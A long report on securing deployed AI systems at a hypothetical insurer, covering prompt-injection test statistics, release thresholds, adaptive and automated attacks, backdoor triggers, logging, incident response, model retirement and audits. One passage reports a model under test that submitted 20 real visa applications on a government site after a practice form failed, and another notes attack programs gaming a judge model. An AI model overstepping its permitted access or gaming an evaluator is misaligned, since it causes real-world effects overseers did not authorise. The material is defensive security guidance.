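Benchmark results soon go out of date. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Opus 5 then beat that result, and on 1 September Anthropic called Fable 5.1 its most robust model so far on the same test.

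A determined attacker would probably do better than these rates suggest. In the public competition, successes grew roughly in line with attempts, and participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks developed against weak models transferred less well to robust models than attacks developed against robust models did to weak ones. A test set of attacks developed against weak models will therefore make a robust model look more secure than it is.

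Other testers report successful attacks where the benchmarks found few. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and describes itself as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services for AI, so it benefits from such findings. But its benchmark is closer to the insurer's work than most, and it doesn't rely on another model to judge whether an attack succeeded.

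### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the insurer runs n independent attacks against its assistant and none succeeds. The true success rate, p, could still be above zero. The probability that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

After 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the rate is 0.99%. If the true rate were 1% or more, a clean run of 300 would happen less than one time in twenty. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the insurer needs 2,995 clean trials. Each further tenfold reduction in the rate requires ten times as many trials.

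| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 720 | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

(The 8.8% given earlier for 40 clean runs comes from a two-sided interval, which is more cautious. For a release decision, only the upper side matters.)

By this measure, Opus 5's result of no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%. A longer test can allow for some successes. No successes in 299 trials, one in 473, or two in 628 all support the claim that the rate is below 1%.

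The trials have to be separate attacks. If the insurer runs 30 different texts ten times each, it has 300 runs but only 30 separate attacks. When the wording largely decides whether an attack works, repeating a text adds little information, and the upper bound on the share of texts that work is closer to 10% than 1%.

### Why an adaptive attacker breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that the attacks in the test are a random sample of the attacks the system will face. That may be roughly true when criminals send the same text to thousands of firms, but not when an attacker studies one system, looks at why an attempt failed and changes the next one. Such an attacker's attempts are not independent, and he needs only one text that works, which he can then reuse.

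*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's programming agent in which none of 72 attack scenarios succeeded in ten runs each. The researcher Johann Rehberger then attacked the agent with a targeted method and succeeded about 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. The test's upper bound on the attack success rate would have been 0.4% if the 720 runs had been independent, or about 4% counting only the 72 scenarios. Both calculations were correct, but Rehberger's method was not among the attacks the test sampled.

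Repeating trials against a fixed list of attacks narrows the estimate of how often those attacks succeed. Even after three thousand trials in which every attack fails, an attack that isn't on the list can still succeed most of the time. Nasr and colleagues point out that failing to break a defence in experiments doesn't prove that it is robust.

The insurer can at least record how hard people tried to break the system. For example, it could report that two experienced testers who knew its defences failed to break it in five days. That is more useful for judging the risk from a determined criminal than an upper bound of 0.1% on the success rate of old attacks. The insurer still needs both kinds of evidence, because it can easily repeat a fixed set of attacks to check whether a change has made the system less secure.

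### A release threshold for the assistant

The insurer should set its threshold before the test, so nobody can adjust it to fit the result. It can calculate the threshold from the loss it is willing to accept, using the annual-risk formula. Suppose criminals try 200 times a year to get the assistant to change an address without the customer's request. Because the insurer holds payments for five days after each change, a successful attempt costs only €1,500 on average. The head of customer service will accept an expected loss of €3,000 a year. The success rate must then be no higher than 3,000 / (200 × 1,500), or 1%. Showing this takes about 300 trials in which no attempt succeeds.

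Without the payment hold, a successful attack might cost €15,000. The highest acceptable success rate would then be 0.1%, and the insurer would need about 3,000 trials without a successful attack. The hold therefore saves the insurer money and about 2,700 tests.

Each goal gets its own threshold:

| Attacker's goal | Test | Condition for release | Who may make an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read or change another customer's policy | A tester takes the model's place and sends forbidden requests | The software refuses every request | Nobody |
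| Change an address without the customer's request | 300 different planted texts, then five days of adaptive attacks by outside testers | No address changes | Nobody |
| Make the assistant misstate what a policy covers | 300 different planted texts | At most three successes (upper bound about 2.6%) | The head of customer service, in writing |
| None (ordinary customers) | 200 normal requests | The assistant completes at least 190 | The head of customer service, in writing |

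The last row is there because an assistant that refused everything would pass all the other tests.

The second row requires that no address in the database changes, and the software around the model can ensure this even when the model fails. Requiring the model to resist every injection for five days would be unrealistic, because skilled testers will probably get it to request an address change at some point.

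Suppose that in the first round the 212th text, hidden in a garage's note, makes the assistant change an address. The insurer halts the release and adds a confirmation page outside the chat. Its software now changes an address only after the customer has confirmed the new one there. Blocking the text's wording would not fix the flaw, because a criminal could rephrase it. The team then repeats the test with 300 new texts, including variants of the one that worked. It keeps the old texts to check that old flaws don't return, but can't reuse them as evidence, since the developers have seen them and may have tuned the system to them.

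The team also must not repeat a failed test without changing the system. An assistant with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the team ran the test ten times with fresh texts, that assistant would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once.

The 300-text test would also wrongly fail an assistant with a true rate of only 0.1% 26% of the time. If the insurer finds that too strict, it can choose the longer test, which allows one success in 473 texts, as long as it does so before testing begins.

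### People and automated attackers

ETSI recommends independent testers but doesn't require them. The insurer's assistant needs them because its developers will mostly try the attacks they thought of while building it, and they may want to meet the launch date. An outside firm has a conflict of interest if it also sells a filter, because it profits from finding problems the filter would solve. Even an honest firm can report no flaws if the client sets a narrow scope. The insurer should let the testers choose their own attacks within the agreed limits and ask for examples of flaws they have found in similar AI systems.

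An AI can do much of the repetitive work of testing. In the simplest method, a language model writes a set of attack texts, a program tries them on the target and scores the results, and the model rewrites the most promising ones for the next round. Nasr and colleagues used this kind of search, and also trained a model to write better attacks by rewarding it for success. In their tests, both worked better than the still unreliable methods that calculate changes to the text from the target's weights. One well-known method of that type needs 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to produce a 20-token suffix.

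People still did better than automated search in a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran with more than 500 participants. On a selection of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. The comparison dates from 2025, and the models that now write attacks are much stronger, so the gap may have narrowed. It also compared one program with hundreds of people, whereas the insurer will hire perhaps two.

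Automated tests are also unreliable when a second model judges whether an attack succeeded, because the attacking program can learn to produce replies that this model wrongly counts as successes. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. The insurer can avoid most of this problem by checking whether the address in the assistant's test database has changed. Misstatements about cover have no such simple check, so a claims expert should read those replies.

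A sensible approach is to run automated attacks overnight after every change to the assistant, and to use human testers before launch and before any major expansion of what it is allowed to do.

### What the report should contain

A reader of the test report should be able to tell exactly what the testers attacked, how hard they tried and what happened. For the address goal, the assistant's report might contain these invented entries:

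| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Supplier's model with its version number, instructions of 9 November 2026, database tool, supplier's filters on |
| Goal | Change an address without the customer's request |
| Attacker's knowledge | Full description of the defences, but no weights |
| Attempts | Two rounds of up to 300 different texts, one run each, then two outside testers for five days (1,900 attempts) |
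| Sign of success | A changed address in the test database |
| Result | First round: one success, after which the insurer added a confirmation page. Second round: none in 300, upper bound 1.0% for texts of this kind. Outside testers: none |
| Ordinary requests | 194 of 200 completed |
| Not tested | The supplier's servers, and messages in languages other than English and German |
| Valid until | 30 June 2027 or the next model version, whichever comes first |

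The report has to keep the failed first round of testing, because a manager who saw only the clean result could not tell that a note from a garage had once been enough to make the system fail.

A single combined score can't replace such entries. Reco, a security vendor, gave Claude Fable 5 an overall risk score of 0.044 after 431 tests of five kinds of risk, including leaking secrets, producing harmful content and wasting resources. The score may help a buyer compare models, but the insurer can't use it to estimate how often someone will change an address, because it combines that kind of failure with several others.

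The full text of each successful attack should go in an annex that only the repair team can read. The insurer should also send these texts to the model's supplier, because the same attacks may work against its other customers' systems. ETSI recommends that developers share their test findings with operators, so the supplier should send its findings to the insurer too. Its list of attacks that nearly worked would be a good starting point for the insurer's testers.

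## Updating, monitoring and retiring the system

The assistant's test report is no longer valid once the model version changes, and the supplier decides when to change it. Under ETSI's standard, developers must notify operators of security updates, and operators must deliver them to end-users. The insurer therefore needs a routine for accepting a new model that it didn't request.

### Replacing the assistant's model

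The insurer has pinned the assistant to one fixed version, so every request goes to the model it tested. On 1 February 2027 the supplier announces that it will withdraw this version on 2 April, which is the 60 days' notice it promised. The insurer's plan, with invented details, looks like this:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The notice arrives, and the insurer tells staff and customers that the model will change |
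| 1–5 | Run the saved attack texts and the 200 ordinary requests on both versions |
| 6–20 | Fix problems, then test with 300 new texts and outside testers |
| 21–34 | Give the new version to 5% of customers for a week, then to 25% |
| 35 | Move everyone to the new version and keep the old one ready |
| 60 | The supplier withdraws the old version |

On the first run, the old model requests an unwanted address change in response to 11 of 500 saved texts, and the new one in response to four. The confirmation page stops all of these changes. But the new model completes only 186 of the 200 ordinary requests, and the insurer requires 190. The model turns away customers who mention a spouse, apparently because it misinterprets their requests as being about somebody else's policy. The team rewrites the assistant's instructions and repeats all the tests, since new wording can also weaken the model's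 resistance to attacks.

Releasing an update in stages catches faults that the tests missed. If the assistant handles 2,000 conversations a day, a first group of 5% of customers produces about 700 in a week. A fault that affects one conversation in 200 has a 97% chance of appearing at least once in those 700, although somebody still has to notice it. Staged release is less useful against attackers, because they may not be in the first group. Each customer should stay on one version, because otherwise an attacker could keep opening new conversations until they reached the weaker one.

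If something goes wrong, the insurer returns to a known good state by restoring the old model together with its old instructions, tools and permissions. It restores them together because nobody has tested the old model with the new instructions. Restoring the old setup doesn't undo what the assistant has already done, so staff need the logs to find and correct any wrong addresses.

After day 60 the old model is no longer available, so the fallback is for staff to write the replies themselves. GAO suggests that organisations keep manual procedures or rule-based tools ready in case AI fails in a critical cybersecurity function, which also works for customer service. The fraud model is easier to restore because the insurer has its own copy of the weights and can keep the matching code with them.

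### When the summariser changes without notice

The insurer cannot pin the summariser to a version and may receive no notice of updates. It can only watch for changes in behaviour, by sending the same 40 planted emails and some ordinary ones to its test mailbox every week.

The summaries will differ in wording each time even if nothing has changed, so the check should count outcomes, such as summaries that repeat a false payment approval or leave out an amount. If the summariser normally follows about four of the 40 planted texts, it would almost never follow 12 in a week by chance. Such a result would probably mean that the supplier had changed the model, its instructions or a filter, but the insurer couldn't tell which.

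By then, staff may have used the changed feature for up to a week. Running the test every night would shorten this to a day. The insurer can't go back to the earlier version, so it must switch the feature off, give it access to fewer mailboxes, or accept the new level of risk while questioning the supplier.

### Flaws that have no patch

According to Microsoft, responders to an ordinary software incident replay what happened, trace the code path to the defect and patch it. They can show that the fix works because the same input always produced the same bad output before the patch. With an AI model, there is no faulty line of code to correct, and one replay without the bad output proves little because the output can vary.

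The insurer can patch the ordinary software around a model as usual. For the model's own behaviour it has four main remedies:

| Remedy | Speed | Side effects | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Weeks for the fraud model; for a rented model, whenever the supplier does it | May spoil scores or replies that used to be right | Uncertain; reworded attacks may still work, and poisoned data left in place can bring the flaw back |
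| Filtering | Hours | Blocks some legitimate text | Usually short, because attackers reword |
| Removing a permission | Minutes | The system can no longer do that task | Lasts until somebody restores the permission |
| Withdrawing a feature | Minutes, if a switch exists | Staff do the work by hand | Lasts while the feature stays off |

The best choice depends on the flaw. Suppose a garage's note makes the assistant wrongly tell customers that their policy covers a hire car. The insurer can remove the assistant's permission to read garages' notes the same day and lose very little, because the assistant rarely needs them to answer customers. Taking away its ability to edit records wouldn't help, because the answers themselves do the harm.

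The fraud model has no tools to take away, so fixing a backdoor in it means removing the fraud ring's old claims from the training data and retraining. Until then, a filter that sends every claim with the odd phrase to an investigator should work better than most filters, because the model learned that particular phrase and the ring can't freely reword it. Close variants might still trigger the backdoor, though, and the ring may have planted a second phrase.

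### What to log

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends keeping at least the prompts, the model's outputs, tool calls, queries to the retrieval system, and the identity of the user or system behind each interaction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend recording changes to identities and privileges, and the information the system retrieved. Investigators need the retrieved information to find the hidden instruction in an indirect prompt injection. A search query shows that the assistant looked for repair notes, but not what the notes said.

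The log should also identify the model version and the instructions in use at the time. ETSI recommends that developers keep an audit log of changes to system prompts and other settings. Without these details, a team investigating a failure months later may test a different version of the assistant from the one that failed.

The logs take up space because each call to a model repeats much of the previous one. If a conversation needs eight calls of 40 kilobytes each, 2,000 conversations a day produce 640 megabytes, or about 234 gigabytes a year. Storing the repeated instructions and policy text once, and referring to them by hash, might cut this to a tenth. Storage is cheap either way, and the bigger burden is finding anything useful in logs that the agencies describe as often repetitive and loosely structured.

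Privacy is harder to deal with, because customers tell the assistant about injuries and debts, and a full log collects all of it in one place. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends keeping the logs but protecting them as an archive of sensitive data. The insurer can restrict who reads the full text and delete it sooner than the record of tool calls.

Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* gives the US federal baseline as six months of searchable logs and a year of retrievable ones. Keeping the full text of the assistant's logs for six months seems defensible. The Drift intruder was inside Salesloft's systems for about five months before customers heard of the intrusion, so a 90-day log would not have covered the start of the attack.

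Agents should have no write access to the logs, and a person should approve any request to delete them. If the insurer uses a language model to read the logs, it should not give that model any tools, because the logs will also contain an attacker's instructions.

### What monitoring can detect

The clearest warnings come from the software around the model. If the assistant requests another customer's policy, the software blocks the request and no data leaks, but the attempt suggests that something has manipulated the model. The agencies recommend prioritizing incidents in which a guardrail blocked something. They also recommend rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, since agents can act faster than people can monitor them.

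General anomaly detectors produce many false alarms. In a system with 2,000 conversations a day, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations raises about 20 false alarms daily. If criminals make 200 attempts a year, it catches one about every two days, so roughly one alarm in 40 is real. A small team will soon stop reading the alarms carefully.

ETSI recommends monitoring for both sudden and gradual changes. Gradual changes take longer to detect, so the insurer can compare the fraud model's monthly share of high scores with what investigators later find. A fall in that share might mean that fraudsters have learned to avoid detection, that somebody poisoned the data, or that the insurer's customers have changed.

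Some attacks leave nothing unusual in the logs. The garage's invoice with the false approval would appear as an ordinary email and summary, so monitoring can't replace the second signature on payments.

### Reporting a flaw

Outsiders will find some flaws first. Suppose a customer discovers a message that makes the insurer's assistant misstate what an insurance policy covers. She finds the contact address in the insurer's published vulnerability disclosure policy and sends the full text of the message. Because the assistant uses a language model, one failed attempt to reproduce the flaw doesn't prove her wrong, so she should also say when she tried the message, how many times, and how often it worked.

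The insurer then works out where the flaw is. If the insurer's own software gave the model unnecessary text, the insurer can fix that. If the model follows the message even without the insurer's tools and data, the supplier needs the report as well. The customer, the insurer and the supplier should agree on a publication date that gives the companies time to act and lets other users of the model protect themselves afterwards.

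Flaws in ordinary software usually get a CVE number, a public identifier that lets makers, customers and scanning tools refer to the same problem. This works well for a package such as LiteLLM, because the CVE record can list the affected versions and the repaired one. A flaw in an AI product can also get a number. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, has one, although customers did not have to install a fix.

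Public vulnerability numbering suits flaws in a model's behaviour much less well than flaws in ordinary software. The same attack text may work on several companies' models, but only some of the time. A retrained model may follow it in 2% of attempts instead of 20%, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as fixed. A supplier may not publish the version numbers that a record needs. Other developers may have built on the model, and nobody knows which of their versions inherited the weakness. The flaw may also be dangerous only in combination with a particular tool, so a severity score for the model alone means little. The insurer should record such flaws in its own register, with the text, the success rate and the tools involved, rather than wait for a public number.

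### The incident plan

ETSI requires developers and operators to create, test and maintain an incident plan and a recovery plan. They would need these plans if, for example, an alert showed somebody using the assistant's database credentials from an unfamiliar server.

The person on duty first contains the damage by cutting the assistant's access to policy records and sending customers to staff. The programme for a May 2026 NIST workshop lists a talk by Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, a security vendor, who argues that containment for agents has to restrict what they are authorised to do rather than isolate parts of the network (NIST, 2026). If a thief is using the stolen credentials from another server, disconnecting the insurer's server won't stop them.

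Somebody must have the authority to take the assistant offline at night. In an example from CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer does it, and the legal team advises. The insurer should let the person on duty act before the lawyers reply, because an hour without the assistant does little harm.

Next, the team revokes every credential on the affected machine, including those that nobody has seen the thief use.

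Preserving evidence can conflict with both steps. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* gives first priority to securing the logs, recording model versions and saving the full sequence of prompts and outputs. CoSAI's plan moves from analysis to containment and looks for the root cause afterwards. The insurer can block access and revoke credentials without wiping or restarting anything, then copy the server's memory and disk. It should also ask the model supplier that night to keep its records, because the supplier normally deletes messages after 30 days.

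The insurer then notifies those who need to act, including affected customers, the supplier and, within the legal deadlines, the authorities. ETSI recommends that developers and operators help end-users limit the harm and that contracts specify how they will do this. The first notice should separate what the insurer has observed from what it suspects. Salesloft's early notices understated the Drift breach and falsely reassured some customers.

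To restore the service, the team rebuilds the server from trusted files, issues new credentials and reruns the security tests. It also checks every record that the thief could have changed. The five-day hold on payments lets the insurer stop a payment if it discovers the false address in time.

The plan also has to cover incidents without an attacker. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them. There were no stolen credentials to revoke, but a strict list of permitted websites would have stopped the model. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness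 and Response* (2026), written with the NSA and CISA, recommends such a list where possible.

### Who is responsible

These ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They cover "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. NIST counts an action caused by prompt injection as instructed by the attacker, so it doesn't treat such an action as the primary cause of a control incident. Slides from the May workshop, NIST's *AI Incident Management*, similarly describe two separate planned projects, one on attacks against AI and one on misuse and malfunction.

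Separating attacks from model errors makes sense when writing guidance, but it is awkward during an incident, so a single response plan for both is safer. If an insurer's assistant tries to change an address that no customer asked it to change, the cause could be a hidden instruction or the model's own mistake. The insurer may need days to find out which, and it has to contain the problem either way.

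According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the workshop's report, the remaining work includes updating NIST's general guide to incident response and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. In notes for a separate working session on its Cyber AI Profile, NIST (2026) argues that distinguishing these roles makes someone explicitly responsible for the risk from the model itself.

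Suppose a garage's note makes the insurer's assistant misinform 300 customers. The supplier made the model that followed the note, the insurer put the note into the prompt, and the customers acted on the answers. The supplier knows the most about the model, but only the insurer can see which customers were affected. ETSI tells both to support end-users but doesn't say which of them should lead. The insurer should settle this with the supplier before an incident by agreeing on who will investigate the model, how quickly each side will hand over its logs, and who will warn the supplier's other customers. If the supplier won't agree, the insurer should plan to contact its own customers without waiting for the supplier's findings.

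### AI-assisted attackers and the time to patch

The insurer also has less time to fix its ordinary software. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen this rise since September. Attackers are using software designed for red teaming, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. One of these red-teaming tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

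The NCSC found that these attackers exploit familiar weaknesses. They search faster and more thoroughly, so a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years can turn up in minutes. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency has seen. The attackers' tools are noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. That may change, since GAO describes a criminal who was already using AI agents in June to test malware against security products.

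Defenders are finding more flaws too. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, notes that large suppliers now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in one update and that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). At that point, in early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The later report is consistent with this, because AI-assisted attackers can do a lot of damage with old flaws and stolen passwords.

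On 1 December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in frontier models changes the risk for every organisation. Two models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to KBY Technologies' summary, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency advises organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet and to patch within hours.

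If attackers can exploit a flaw two days after its fix appears, a firm that installs fixes every 30 days is exposed to each flaw for about 13 days on average and 28 days at most. A firm that installs each fix within 12 hours of its release isn't exposed unless attackers knew about the flaw before the fix appeared.

Patching within hours conflicts with the careful update routine and risks installing a compromised release, as in the LiteLLM case, where the newest version was malicious. The insurer can therefore set a different routine for each type of update. It installs security fixes for internet-facing servers within hours, after a short automatic test and with a way to roll them back. Before it installs a package from a public repository, someone confirms that the maintainers announced the release, then pins the new version by its hash. A new language model still gets the full five weeks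 of testing and staged release, unless the old one has a flaw more dangerous than an untested replacement.

Keeping servers off the public internet also reduces the number that need urgent patches. The fraud model, for example, should not be reachable from the internet.

### Retiring a system

When a firm decommissions a model or system, ETSI requires it to involve the data custodians and securely delete the "applicable data and configuration details". This provision doesn't mention weights, search indexes, backups or credentials, so the insurer needs its own list. For the fraud model it might be:

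| Item | Where copies may remain | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Claims system, training server, scheduled jobs | Revoke them first, then check the logs for programs that still try to use them |
| Weights | Production server, data scientists' laptops, compressed copies | Delete, apart from one encrypted offline copy if a dispute may require it |
| Training data | Training server, test sets, shared folders | Delete the copies; keep the original claims as long as the law requires |
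| Search indexes and stored text vectors | Databases and caches | Delete, because they can reveal parts of the text |
| Backups | Tapes and cloud storage | Destroy their separate encryption key, or record the date on which they expire |
| Logs | Log archive | Delete when their normal retention period ends |

Deciding whether to delete the weights is difficult. A claimant may challenge a decision two years later, and the insurer might be unable to explain the score without the model. But the weights also retain traces of the personal data used in training, and deleting the dataset doesn't remove them. Keeping one locked copy with a named owner and a deletion date is a reasonable compromise.

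When a firm retires a system, it should revoke the system's credentials first, because a forgotten connection can stay active after the product that used it is gone. A firm that leaves Drift, which Salesloft is retiring, should itself revoke the product's tokens in Salesforce and in the firm's email system, even if Salesloft promises to do so.

When the insurer retires the assistant, it can verify some of the supplier's work. It can confirm that the old keys no longer work, that the account is closed, and that its own systems block the supplier's connections. But it can't inspect the supplier's backups or confirm that no engineer kept a copy of the conversations. If the insurer planted a fake customer with a unique email address in the data beforehand, a later message to that address may reveal that a copy survived, but the absence of messages doesn't prove that every copy was deleted.

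For the rest, the insurer has to rely on a written statement from the supplier. It should list what the supplier deleted and when, say when the last backup expires, and cover the supplier's own suppliers. If the supplier further trained a model on the insurer's data, the statement should also cover that model's weights. The insurer needs the same statement for the summariser, covering stored summaries and any index of the mailboxes, because switching off the feature may leave both in place.

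## How far organisations meet the requirements, and what can be verified

Most organisations do less about AI security than the hypothetical insurer, though surveys disagree about how much less. The surveys also rely on what organisations report about themselves, and outsiders still have no established way to check those reports.

### What organisations report

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) surveyed 804 people in 92 countries, about two-thirds of them senior executives, between 25 August and 1 October 2025. Of those who answered the question, 64% said their organisation had a "process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them", with 40% reporting periodic reviews and 24% only a single assessment. Roughly a third said their organisation had none.

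A year earlier the figure was 37%, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), which drew on answers from 321 people in September and October 2024. The rise is too large to be chance, since random samples of these sizes would have margins of error of only about five points for the first survey and three for the second. But the Forum doesn't report choosing people at random, and the second group was more than twice as large as the first, so some of the rise may come from a change in who answered.

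A UK government survey from almost the same months gives a much lower figure. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT) and the Home Office, covers a random sample of 2,112 businesses interviewed between August and December 2025. About 31% were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24% had security practices to manage its risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to. Businesses that were only considering AI had less reason to have such practices. But even if all the businesses with these practices were among the 21% of the sample already using AI tools, only about 35% of those users would have them.

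The two surveys used different questions and covered very different organisations. Most UK businesses have fewer than ten employees, whereas the Forum counts a firm with 1,000 employees as small. An insurer with several thousand staff is more comparable to the Forum's respondents, and a three-person insurance broker to the UK survey's.

Only 15% of UK businesses, and 48% of large ones, formally review the security risks from their immediate suppliers. When buying software, 38% of businesses don't treat security as a major concern because they buy from established companies. This is reasonable only if those companies have made their software secure. One medium-sized firm bought a customer-records system that didn't support a second login step, and adopted it even after an employee pointed this out during the installation.

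### Why having a process proves little

The insurer could have answered yes to the Forum's question because it had tested its assistant, even though the summariser was running untested. The question is also about assessment before deployment, so a yes doesn't show whether a firm reassesses the system when a supplier later replaces the model. Periodic reviews are better, but a firm counts as having them even if it only fills in the same form every year or tests only against a fixed list of old attacks.

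People who answer surveys about security may not know the answers. DSIT and the Home Office surveyed the person most responsible for security in each business, yet 18% of businesses still didn't know whether they held any of three common security certificates. It is much harder to know whether an AI review would catch a real attack.

### What breach surveys can show

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports on a study of 602 organisations that had all suffered a data breach. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, works with IBM on the study. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), the organisations came from 16 countries and 17 industries. IBM sells data-security products and advertises them beside these findings, so it benefits if readers decide they need more controls.

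In Emerging Europe's *Policy without control*, 21% of 602 organisations reported an attack on an AI model or application, up from 13% the year before, although wider use of AI could account for the increase. Of the organisations with such a breach, 92% lacked proper AI access controls, such as role-based limits and a second login step. Only 40% of all 602 organisations used access controls on AI models and data.

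Written policies had not become more common among breached organisations. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that 68% of them lacked policies to oversee AI use or to manage tools that staff adopt without approval, compared with 63% in IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. This finding and the Forum's more hopeful trend can both be true, because IBM's sample includes only organisations that had a breach.

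The fact that 92% of victims lacked access controls can't show that these controls prevent attacks. If 92% of all firms lacked the controls and the controls did nothing, we would expect 92% of victims to lack them too. To judge whether the controls work, we also need to know how common they are among firms that were not victims.

IBM's figures allow a partial comparison between organisations that had an AI incident and those that suffered some other kind of breach. Organisations that had an AI incident and lacked controls make up 19.3% of the sample (0.21 × 0.92), and those that had one despite controls make up 1.7%. Since 40% of the sample had controls and 60% didn't, AI incidents affected about 4% of organisations with controls (1.7/40) and 32% of those without (19.3/60).

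Much of the eightfold difference may come from the wording. A firm judges whether its controls were "proper" after they have failed to stop an attack, so the same weak controls could count as present in the 40% and as missing in the 92%. Firms that restrict access to AI probably also take more care elsewhere, and a firm whose controls stopped every attack is not in the sample.

The cost figures have similar limits. IBM puts the average loss from prompt injection at $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. But only about 126 organisations had an AI incident, so the prompt injection average is based on even fewer. Emerging Europe reports that identity and access management was associated with breach costs about $226,000 below average. The study measured each factor in isolation, so other practices at well-run firms may explain part of the saving.

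More useful to the insurer is IBM's account of causes, which traces many of the AI breaches to compromised connections between programs, vulnerable applications or badly configured cloud services. This finding supports Lai and Spring's advice to start with ordinary security. But it may overstate the share of ordinary causes, because an investigator can find a misconfigured server more easily than a malicious instruction hidden in one email among thousands.

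Another problem with surveys that include firms without breaches is that a firm that improves its security may report more attacks, because it notices more of them. DSIT and the Home Office found that 69% of large UK businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 42% of those with fewer than ten employees, although large businesses have far more controls. Attackers may target large businesses more, but these businesses also monitor their systems better.

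### How an outsider could check

An outside assessor has to decide what counts as meeting each requirement. TS 104 216, a conformity assessment for EN 304 223, is meant to settle this, but ETSI was still developing it in January 2026, according to Wired-Gov, a UK public-sector news service.

Some requirements are easy to check. An assessor can test whether the insurer logs what its assistant does by changing an address in the test system and looking for the change in the log. The duty to evaluate access controls is harder to check. An assessor could accept a signed evaluation as proof, or log in as one customer and try to read another's policy. Reading the evaluation takes an hour but doesn't show that the controls work. If the assessment method allows either kind of evidence, most firms will offer the document. Even a strict assessment of the mandatory provisions would leave out those that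 ETSI only recommends, such as analysing the logs.

A pass also goes out of date when the system changes. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, describes another ETSI specification, TS 104 008, which replaces one-off audits with continuous assessment. For the assistant, that could mean a program that sends forbidden requests every night and records whether the software refused them, in a log the assessor can read.

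In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues describe a broader approach called assurance. In their terms, an audit mainly checks a finished system's results for breaches of the rules. Assurance also examines how people built and run the system, starts earlier, and aims to improve it. The assessor first establishes who is responsible for what at each stage, then interviews those people, examines data and test results, and rates the system against a table of good practice. For the fraud model, this would mean talking to investigators and claimants as well as data scientists. An investigator might mention that colleagues label claims "honest" when they run out of time, which a scan of the training server would not reveal.

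Kim and colleagues tried their method on a tool that tags business documents in a large private company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing. Neither trial was mainly a test of security. The researchers also interviewed six experts, who were broadly positive about the method. This is weak evidence that the method works better than the alternatives, because the researchers applied it themselves and had no comparison group. They acknowledge that a one-off audit might find similar problems. They also don't claim to show that a better process causes a better system, which would take long studies across many fields.

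From 2028, Illinois will be the first US state to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), auditors must be independent and have deep access to non-public information, and they should state how much confidence their findings justify. Verification should be continuous and take account of changes to the systems. A yearly audit could miss a model that a developer released and withdrew between two visits. It would still be useful if auditors assessed the whole company and not only particular models, as the paper recommends, because how a company protects its model weights changes more slowly than its products.

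The insurer will learn little about its own systems from the audits. If the assistant's supplier is a large frontier developer, an auditor may examine how the developer guards and tests its models, but not the instructions, tokens and permissions that the insurer added. The office-software supplier may not need an audit, even if it rents its model from a company that does.

### Why buyers can't judge their suppliers

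Gekker and colleagues argue that organisations can't reliably assess the security of the AI suppliers they depend on, because there is no agreed procedure for an AI security audit. Existing procedures don't cover some attacks, such as poisoning training data or using a model's answers to copy it. Many attacks specific to AI don't yet have reliable tests. A supplier with excellent security therefore has no accepted way to prove it, and a buyer can't easily tell its answers from a careless supplier's. The same uncertainty applies to the supplier's own suppliers. When the insurer compared three suppliers for its assistant, it could rank them by what they disclosed and promised, but not by how well they would resist an attack.

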